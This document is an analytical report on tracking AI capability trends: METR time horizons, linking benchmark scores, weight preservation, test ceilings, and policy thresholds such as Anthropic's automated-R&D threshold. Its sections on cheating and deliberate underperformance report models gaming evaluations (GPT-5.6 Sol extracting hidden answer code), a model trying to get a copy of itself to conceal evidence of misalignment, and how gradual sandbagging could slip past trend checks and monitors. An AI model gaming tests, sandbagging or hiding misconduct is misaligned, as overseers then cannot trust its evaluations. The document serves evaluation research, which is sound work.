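C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes that together best reproduce the known scores. The method does not use release dates or human completion times.

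Only the difference between C and D affects the score, so adding five to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the scores. The researchers therefore set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy benchmark. They also set its slope to one, because doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes wouldn't change the scores either.

This is also why tests with no models in common cannot be put on the same scale. If one group of models took only the old tests and another took only the new ones, a researcher could add five to the capability of every new model and the difficulty of every new test without changing any predicted score. The data would fit equally well whether the new models were far ahead of the old ones or behind them.

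A single shared model, one that has taken both an old test and a new one, can be enough to compare models that took only one of them. Suppose both tests have a slope of one, a 2023 model scores 50% on the old test, and a 2026 model scores 50% on the new one. A 2024 model takes both and scores 88% on the old test and 12% on the new. Its capability is two units above the difficulty of the old test and two units below that of the new one, so the 2026 model is four units ahead of the 2023 model. If the slope of the new test is unknown, the comparison requires at least two shared models of different ability. A shared model that scores 100% on the old test is little help, because any sufficiently capable model would get that score.

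Linked scores can partly replace a missing measurement. The researchers compared their capability scores with METR's original data and found a fairly close match, with an R² of 0.85 (a perfect match would be 1). They also give a formula for converting a score into a time horizon, exp(3.69C − 4.58), which gives these results in minutes:

| Model | Capability score | Horizon from the formula | METR, 170 tasks | METR, 228 tasks |
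|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 1.60 | 4 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

If METR had never tested the first GPT-4, the model's scores on other benchmarks would have given a rough idea of its time horizon. The table makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because the researchers probably used some of the models in it to fit the formula.

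Linking works less well for narrower abilities because it gives each model a single capability score, although models have different strengths. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a test of software repairs and worse on one that involves images. In Palisade's replication test, Claude Opus 4.5 was far better at starting a copy than GPT-5.1, which was released the same month. A general capability score would probably have missed most of that difference.

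Many benchmarks also overlap too little with METR's data, with 20 of the 38 sharing fewer than five models. Linking a withdrawn model to newer ones requires scores recorded while it was available, so the method reduces the need for early testing but doesn't remove it.

### Which measurements testers can still make later

How much a tester loses by waiting depends on what happens to the models, the people and the records in the meantime:

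| Measurement | Can testers make it later? |
|---|---|
| Models with open weights | Yes, but an old model may need its own scaffold |
| Closed models still on sale | Yes, until the developer withdraws them |
| Withdrawn models whose weights the developer kept | Only if the developer runs them for testers |
| Withdrawn models whose weights no longer exist | No, although testers can try a substitute or link old scores |
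| Unreleased models | Only if the developer kept them and gives access |
| New analyses of old test runs | Yes, if someone saved the detailed results |
| Human completion times | Mostly |

METR has already used saved results to recalculate its time horizons and correct its regularization mistake, and Nguyen and Fithian used them for their reanalysis without rerunning any models. METR publishes its raw data and keeps both versions of the time-horizon results online. Saving results takes very little effort and lets researchers correct errors in the analysis later, but not errors in the tasks or the scaffold.

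Preserving the models themselves is up to the developers. In November 2025 Anthropic published its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes the central promise to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models in significant internal use from that date on. Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that this went beyond anything he had seen at other labs, but that practical access to old models was still missing.

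That gap matters for testers because weights on a company's servers are useless to someone who cannot run them. Anthropic retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to their number. In *Model deprecations*, the company acknowledges that "researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies" and says it hopes to make past models public again, but gives no date. Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026). Unusually, paying users can still use it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

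The case for testing early would be much weaker if developers kept every important model and let outside testers run it on request. Anthropic's commitment covers keeping models but not giving outside testers access. Giving a few testing organisations a right of access would presumably cost far less than reopening old models to the public, because a time-horizon evaluation takes only about a thousand runs.

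A developer can release and withdraw a model without anyone measuring it. METR has limited capacity and doesn't promise to cover every notable release. In mid-2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no time horizon estimate. If their developers withdraw these models before they are measured, the gaps in the record may be permanent.

Unreleased models are the hardest to retest later. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR (2026) had access to it for ten business days and ran a small number of tests. Its assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR can test a model like this again once it is on sale, but not a version that stays inside the company. If staff used that version only briefly, the commitment to preserve weights may not cover it. Outsiders can measure an improvement between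 versions of one model, like the one AISI found in Mythos Preview, only if someone tests the older version while it exists.

Human completion times are much easier to collect late, since they do not depend on any AI model. METR could still time more people on its longest tasks, and better times would improve the estimates for every model that attempted those tasks, including withdrawn ones. But professionals increasingly work with AI. Kwa and colleagues discarded attempts in which people used forbidden AI tools, and they warn that human scores on the RE-Bench research tasks may be too high because those participants were allowed to use AI. Skilled programmers who still work at full speed without AI will probably get harder to find each year.

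## How test ceilings, cheating and deliberate underperformance affect the record

Warning time depends heavily on the newest and most capable models, and their scores are the hardest to trust. The tasks may be too easy for these models, or the models may cheat or deliberately underperform.

### When models outgrow the tasks

To find a model's 50% time horizon, testers need tasks that the model often fails. METR's set of 228 tasks has few that the strongest models still often fail. According to The Decoder, only five are designed to take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. Most of the long tasks also lack measured human times.

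The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows the effect of the test ceiling. Its time horizon is put at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 12 times the bottom, compared with four times for GPT-5. At recent growth rates, horizons would take about a year to grow from the bottom of the interval to the top.

The estimate also depends on choices that hardly affect older models. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon in several reasonable ways:

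- Using only the private tasks, which are about 85% of the set, lowers it from 12 hours to 7.2. Most of the difference comes from a few machine learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.
- Other curves relating task length to success lower it by up to 35%.
- Correcting for errors in the human completion times might lower it by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to 60%. The longest times in a noisy set tend to be overestimates.

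In another check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and with so few long tasks to constrain the other end, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

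An error that affects only the newest models can look like a change in the growth rate. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. A 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of two months, whereas 7.2 hours implies nearly five months. (This assumes that Opus 4.5's horizon stays the same on the private tasks. Most models' horizons moved by no more than 10%.) Measured from the first GPT-4, reducing Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 to 7.2 hours lengthens the doubling time by only about 11%. A long record therefore keeps the estimate of the average rate fairly stable, but it cannot show whether growth has just sped up if the latest score is this uncertain.

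*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a more extreme example from a test of what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. On the short-answer tasks, the estimated time horizon was 150 minutes. The set lacked longer tasks, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks lasting two to 96 hours and assumed the model would score zero on all ten. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes. Near a test's ceiling, an estimate can depend mostly on assumptions about tasks that haven't been written.

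### Replacing a test before it runs out

Testers can use the trend from an early baseline to forecast when models will outgrow the test. In January 2026, METR's doubling time of 131 days implied that the best model would reach 16 hours around late June. METR posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May, so the forecast would have been six or seven weeks late. That is a small error, but five months' notice is not much time to build a new test.

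METR (2025) was building longer tasks in November 2025, a year before it published results from the extended set. If replacing a test takes a year and horizons double every 3.6 months, horizons grow tenfold in that time. Testers would then have to start replacing a test that tops out at 16 hours when the best model's horizon reaches about 1.6 hours. OpenAI's o3 had passed that point by April 2025.

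Older results can also make estimates near the ceiling steadier. METR normally fits each model's curve separately, including how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When METR compared alternatives, a version with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. In that version, older models' results help set the slope, which the newest model's own results barely determine. Opus 4.6's horizon is then a little over eight hours, and correcting for errors in the human times changes it by 6%, compared with 36% under the usual method.

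The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update raised the ceiling enough to measure horizons of about a working week. They probably improved the estimates of human completion times less, because a professional needs a week for each timed attempt at such a task.

A harder test does not automatically extend the record, either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run. Full solutions went from 0% to 100% with no measurement in between, and these results are not enough to calculate a growth rate. Starting the tests earlier would only have added more zeros. Partial scores might have shown a trend, as the milestones did in Palisade's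 replication test.

### Why AISI limits the text a model can use

AISI handles high scores differently in its cyber time-horizon series, where it limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The limit covers the text an agent processes while it works, so an agent that reaches the limit while still exploring a system fails the task.

According to AISI, success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit are so high that it cannot calculate time horizons. With the limit, models still fail some tasks, so AISI can compare them, but the scores understate what they can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks, 40 times as many, and thinks that performance would probably still improve beyond that.

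The token limit may also make progress look slower than it is. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from more tokens. If so, a fixed limit hides more of a new model's ability than an old one's. AISI's record is therefore reasonable for comparing models under equal conditions, but judging whether the latest model has crossed a danger threshold calls for a separate run with a generous token limit.

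A token limit only delays saturation. Claude Mythos Preview got a perfect score on AISI's six longest tasks even with the limit in place, and the longest task takes an expert just 12 hours. AISI could lower the limit, but it would then have to rerun older models or rescore their saved runs at the new limit to keep the scores comparable.

### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

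In its summary of the June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) gives three estimates of Sol's time horizon:

| How METR scored runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

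The scoring rule matters this much because it can move a model's success rate across the 50% line. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves six properly, fails six and cheats on eight. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if testers leave those runs out and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore shorter than the length of these tasks under the first rule, equal to it under the second and longer under the third.

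Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do a task it may not have properly tried. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the runs assumes that they would have gone like the others, which is doubtful if models cheat most where they are stuck. For Sol, excluding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

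Testers should therefore fix the scoring rule before they see any results, because someone who chooses it afterwards can defend almost any conclusion. A developer might prefer 11 hours to avoid triggering safeguards, or 270 to impress customers. Changing the rule for one model would also make its score incomparable with earlier ones. METR already had a standard rule, so readers can at least compare Sol's 11.3 hours with Opus 4.6's 12.

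A fixed rule still depends on catching the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. If these methods improve, newer models will lose successes that would have counted for older models, and the trend will look flatter than it should. Testers can correct for this by running the new checks on old transcripts, if they saved them.

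METR cited the long-term trend in AI capabilities, along with other benchmark scores from OpenAI, as a reason to believe Sol was not far beyond other leading models. METR's January data support this, since they imply a horizon of about 16 hours for the best model in late June. The 11.3-hour figure is half a doubling below that, which is ordinary scatter, while the 270-hour figure is four doublings above it.

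This reasoning is sensible but somewhat circular. If testers reject a surprising score because it does not fit the trend, they cannot learn from it that the trend has changed. A model that really had jumped ahead might have looked much the same in June, at least on METR's own tasks. The other benchmarks are important because they are a partly separate check.

Testers can also track cheating over time. In April, gentic.news reported that GPT-5.4 had a horizon of 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure and about 13 hours when it counted as success, a ratio of 2.3. For Sol, about three months later, the ratio was 24. Two models from one developer are too few to establish a trend, and METR cautions that the wording of instructions also affects how often models cheat. Still, a rising ratio is a useful warning that the main series is becoming unreliable.

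That trend may since have reversed. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. Less cheating would make time horizons easier to measure, but it could also cause a jump in the record. If the model in the example stopped cheating and succeeded legitimately on four of those eight attempts, its score under METR's rule would rise from 30% to 50% with no change in ability.

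Less visible cheating could also mean that models have become better at hiding it. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR could become more concerned if later models show much less misbehaviour, since those models may have learned to evade detection. It adds that a traditional pre-release test cannot determine whether they have, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

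### Looking for deliberate underperformance

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) makes it look less capable. Underestimating a model is the more dangerous error for anyone relying on evaluations for early warning. A model might sandbag because it recognises a test and expects a high score to have consequences, such as restrictions on its use.

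AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests for signs that models were underperforming on purpose. It found no model that wrote about intending to underperform, although in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. AISI accepts that models could be underperforming on purpose in ways its monitor cannot detect.

AISI tested its detection methods on models that researchers had told to underperform. For small models, a method that examines a model's internal activity worked well on both easy and hard tasks, but monitors that read only the model's text became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both methods were less accurate with a larger model on a more complex task involving outside tools. Detection is difficult partly because models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, and these can look like deliberate underperformance.

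METR (2025) had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating, so it could detect at least some unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

In 2026, METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR's summary does not describe any sandbagging, but a model that can recognise tests and sometimes conceals what it has done has much of what sandbagging requires.

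### How a trend can expose a low score

Testers need a trend to judge whether a score is suspiciously low, and a one-off test doesn't provide one. From the trend, they can calculate what score to expect from the next frontier model and how far a model that isn't deliberately underperforming might differ from that score. This range narrows as the record gets longer.

Take the earlier example in which models typically fall half a doubling above or below the trend line. Suppose the line predicts 16 hours for a model released three months after the last one in the record. These are the ranges in which about 95% of such models would land:

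| Record | Expected range |
|---|---|
| 12 models over 3 years | 6.5 to 40 hours |
| 4 models over 6 months | 1.2 to 220 hours |

A score of four hours would be a clear reason to investigate given the three-year record, but would look normal with only the six-month record. This is probably how starting early helps most in dealing with sandbagging.

A low score does not prove that a model underperformed deliberately. The model may be smaller or cheaper than its predecessors, the scaffold may suit it poorly, or the developer may have concentrated on other abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 copied a model's weights less often than GPT-5 in Palisade's replication test, and nobody has shown that this was deliberate. Testers can narrow the explanation by comparing the low score with the model's results on ordinary benchmarks. A model that follows the trend in general software work but falls far below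 it on self-replication deserves more attention than one that is weak at both.

A model could also deliberately underperform by a wide margin and still fall within the expected range. In November 2025, METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "on-trend", with a horizon of two hours and 42 minutes and an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. That was a reasonable description, but a model that had a five-hour horizon and hid nearly half of it would have received the same one.

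Gradual underperformance is much harder to catch. Suppose models' true horizons double every four months, but each new model deliberately underperforms slightly more than the last, so the measured horizons double every six. With a release every three months, each model adds only a quarter of a doubling to the shortfall, which is less than the normal scatter. No model falls noticeably below the measured trend line, because the underperformance has made the line too shallow.

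After two years, the true horizon is four times the measured one, so if testers measure 16 hours, the true figure is 64. For the illustrative threshold of 167 hours, they would calculate about 20 months of warning when they had only five and a half. In this case a long record makes matters worse, because it gives testers confidence in the wrong rate.

A trend also cannot reveal sandbagging that affects every model in it equally. If sandbagging halves every model's measured time horizon, the measured growth rate is still correct, but every forecast date is one doubling time too late, which is four months in this example.

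The record is safest if it begins with models that were too weak to underperform deliberately, such as GPT-2. Testers do not necessarily need to evaluate these models when they are released, since a stored model does not learn new behaviour. But they need enough of them to estimate a rate of change, and the supply is limited. AISI found that even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier could underperform subtly when told to, so today's models may already be too capable to be a trustworthy starting point.

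### What starting early can and cannot fix

An early baseline reduces the damage from saturation if testers use the trend to prepare harder tasks in time. With cheating and sudden underperformance, it only helps testers notice a break in the series. They then have to read transcripts, rerun tests or question the developer to find out what changed.

An early baseline does not address gradual or uniform sandbagging, undetected cheating, or missing human completion times for very long tasks. Better detection methods might help with the first two, and testers could apply them to the whole record if they had saved the transcripts.

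## Policies and assessments that depend on past rates of progress

Developers and governments use trends in AI capabilities in at least three ways. Some developers have set capability thresholds as a multiple of an earlier rate of progress. The European Union, in its voluntary code, asks developers to forecast when their models will reach a higher level of risk. Governments also use trends to decide when to start preparing, though usually no rule requires them to.

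### Thresholds set as a multiple of past progress

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold of this kind for AI that speeds up AI research. They worry about this ability because it could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner.

In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model whose capability is "Critical" needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes the two ways a model can reach that level in AI research. It can be a superhuman research scientist, or it can bring about a "generational" improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies that such a step took about 20 weeks in 2024.

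Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, also has two routes. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also consider it met if two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant AI help, and twice as fast as the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
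- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

The February 2026 version named 2018 to 2024 as the comparison period. Anthropic clarified the definition in April after readers found it unclear, and the July version gives no dates. Both companies' thresholds are voluntary. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements such as California's SB 53 in separate documents.

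Nobody can check such a threshold without old records. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once its models improve twice as fast as they did before AI helped with the research. This year its best model gained 24 points on a capability index. In the three years before AI began to help, the gains were 9, 15 and 9 points.

| What the developer knows about the earlier years | Earlier rate | This year's multiple |
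|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unknown | Cannot be calculated |
| The last year only | 9 points | 2.7 |
| All three years, averaged | 11 points | 2.2 |
| All three years, fastest only | 15 points | 1.6 |

A developer with only one year of old records would conclude that it had crossed the threshold, but would reach the opposite conclusion with all three years and a rule like Anthropic's that uses the fastest stretch. Testing this year's model more thoroughly would not help, because the missing number is from an earlier year. Developers can now learn more about the years before AI contributed to research only by testing stored models or linking old scores statistically.

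If the old measurements are noisy, noise has probably exaggerated the rate of progress in the stretch that looks fastest. A developer with poor records who uses that stretch will therefore tend to set the threshold too high and notice the acceleration too late.

### Why faster researchers are not the same as faster progress

Anthropic warns that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Fitting two such years into one would mean an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate.

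Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress grows only with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that researchers would need to work about ten times as fast. On the same assumptions, but ignoring the harder ideas, researchers who worked three times as fast would make overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

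Developers cannot use a survey of researchers in place of a record of their models' past performance. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated the answers as very loose evidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment appears to be the most thorough public attempt to measure such a multiple. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

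METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR did not try the unreleased models, but it had their scores and the dates when most employees could start using them.

| Analysis | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
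| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Main analysis with models from all developers added | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using other evidence as well | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the 1.5 to 2.8 interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also found that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. Most of the team, but not all, thought the overall figure was about 2.

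METR's comparison also differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's models improved relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is. The multiple would be smaller if measured against the fastest earlier stretch. But AI tools were probably already helping a little in 2025, which would make the earlier rate too high for a comparison with unaided research.

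### Other explanations for the faster trend

A single jump in scores can look like faster growth. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15. Steady growth of 15 points plus one jump of 14 would also add 29 points in a year, but growth would then return to 15. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit this pattern, with the jump at Claude Mythos Preview. The internal models do not fit it, because their scores kept rising quickly afterwards.

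dprkay suggests a mixture, in which Mythos brought a jump and growth since then has been 1.63 times as fast as before. That would be a real acceleration, but not a doubling.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist accepts the doubling but disputes its cause. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and agents were not yet good enough to have caused the change. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, so reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) may have had the same effect there, but later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds that progress on several measures sped up in 2024, seemingly when reasoning models arrived.

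This is a good objection, and METR partly agrees with it. METR thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It confidently rules out faster growth in training compute. But OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster rate after 2024 without much help from agents, so a lasting increase does not by itself show that AI caused it. Other evidence is needed to distinguish the two explanations, and METR's reasons for favouring AI are redacted.

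The cause of an acceleration matters a lot for forecasts, because a better training method may raise the rate of progress once, whereas AI that improves its successors could raise it repeatedly. The cause matters less for Anthropic's threshold, because the policy requires only that automation is a plausible explanation.

Anthropic said it redacted most of the key evidence because the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement about whether the threshold has been crossed. METR was at least free to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material.

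### How Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold

In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

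On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company announced this in an amendment to its share-offering prospectus, and based it on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

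This provision seems sensible, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its 2 November filing that it had recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic does not identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the things it could not discuss.

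Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans include recording all critical AI development activity, using AI to search the records for threats, and ambitious research on security. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. The policy is voluntary, although US securities law applies to what the company tells investors about it.

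### Whether one number can set the pace

Some developers now want to use measurements like these to slow AI development. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

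In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change it by altering how they train the model or format the test. A limit on loss would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

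oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives figures that show the size of the first problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, and scored only 137. At the earlier rate of about 15 points a year, the difference between GPT-4o and o3 is about a year and a half of progress that a limit on loss would have missed.

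Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast loss falls but not the loss values themselves. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and wants to share data with OpenAI and others. These proposals are not binding on any company.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing three other measurements: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published a snapshot of each. The snapshots will become a useful record of pace if Anthropic repeats the measurements in the same way.

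### Duties to forecast

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes closest to a legal duty to forecast. Developers who sign it define tiers of risk, each at least partly by what a model can do. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts made with other companies. Developers have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

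Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it meets this requirement, and need not forecast dates to do so. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

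A developer needs a growth rate to make this forecast. Suppose its best model scores 160 on a capability index and the developer expects the next tier to begin at 170. A model would reach that tier in about eight months at 15 points a year, or about four months at 29. Because people disagree about whether Anthropic's recent pace will last, the time in an official forecast could vary by a factor of two. A developer could reasonably give a range of dates instead of a single one.

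No US state law seems to require a similar forecast. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they define and test for dangerous capabilities. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries could form a longitudinal record if developers repeated the same tests each time, but the law does not require them to. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a broadly similar approach.

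SB 53 also shows how progress can make a fixed threshold out of date. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, Anthropic used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Lawmakers who set such a threshold need to know how quickly developers are learning to do more with less computing power.

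### Deciding when to prepare

AISI measures how fast AI models are improving at hacking, partly to inform how governments prepare. It works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses and has published guidance on using AI models to find weaknesses in software. AISI has no power to regulate developers, and businesses do not have to follow the Centre's advice.

AISI says the shortening doubling time in its hacking tests cannot show when AI will reach a particular threshold or how well AI would attack defended systems. It still advises organisations to invest in security now.

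That advice would be good even if progress were slower, because basic security is worth having anyway. Knowing the rate more precisely matters when preparing early is expensive. For example, a hospital that must replace old equipment to protect its network might reasonably spread the work over five years if progress is slow, but not if it is fast.

The SAFE AI Act, a proposed US law, would go further by letting the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The proposal is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

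A limit on the rate of AI progress would be hard to enforce over short periods. Suppose the limit is three doublings of the time horizon a year, and models typically fall half a doubling above or below the trend. If a regulator estimated the growth rate from two models released three months apart, the estimate would have a standard error of 2.8 doublings a year. A developer whose models were improving at exactly the permitted rate could appear to be making almost nine doublings a year, or its models could appear to be getting worse. With nine models released over two years, the likely range would narrow to 2.5 to 3.5 doublings a year, but by then time horizons would have grown 64-fold.

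The draft's 18-month delay would be a good time to build a record, because a regulator that already had one would not have to wait two years for a first estimate. The government could also turn the speed limit into a series of dated levels, such as no model above 80 hours before July and none above 160 hours before the following January. Inspectors would then have to check only one model at a time. Lawmakers would still need the past rate of progress to choose the schedule, since levels that rise faster than models improve would not slow anyone down.

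### When a level is enough

Many safety decisions can be made without knowing past rates of progress. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI has also said that it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Knowing how quickly earlier models had improved would not have changed what the company needed to do about a model it already had.

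| Decision | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Whether a model is safe to release | Its level |
| Whether a model needs safeguards during development | Its level |
| Whether AI has doubled the pace of AI research | A current rate and an earlier one |
| When a model will reach the next risk tier | The current level and a rate |
| When to start building a slow safeguard | The current level, a rate and the time the work takes |
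| Whether a developer has broken a speed limit | A rate, or a level on a set date |

Rates are also easier to misread than levels. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while Anthropic's estimate six weeks before METR's report was at least 1.5 times. A rule that triggers at exactly two times requires more precision than anyone has. Phasing in stronger safeguards as the estimate rises would be less sensitive to small errors, and Anthropic says that earlier thresholds with milder measures might be sensible.

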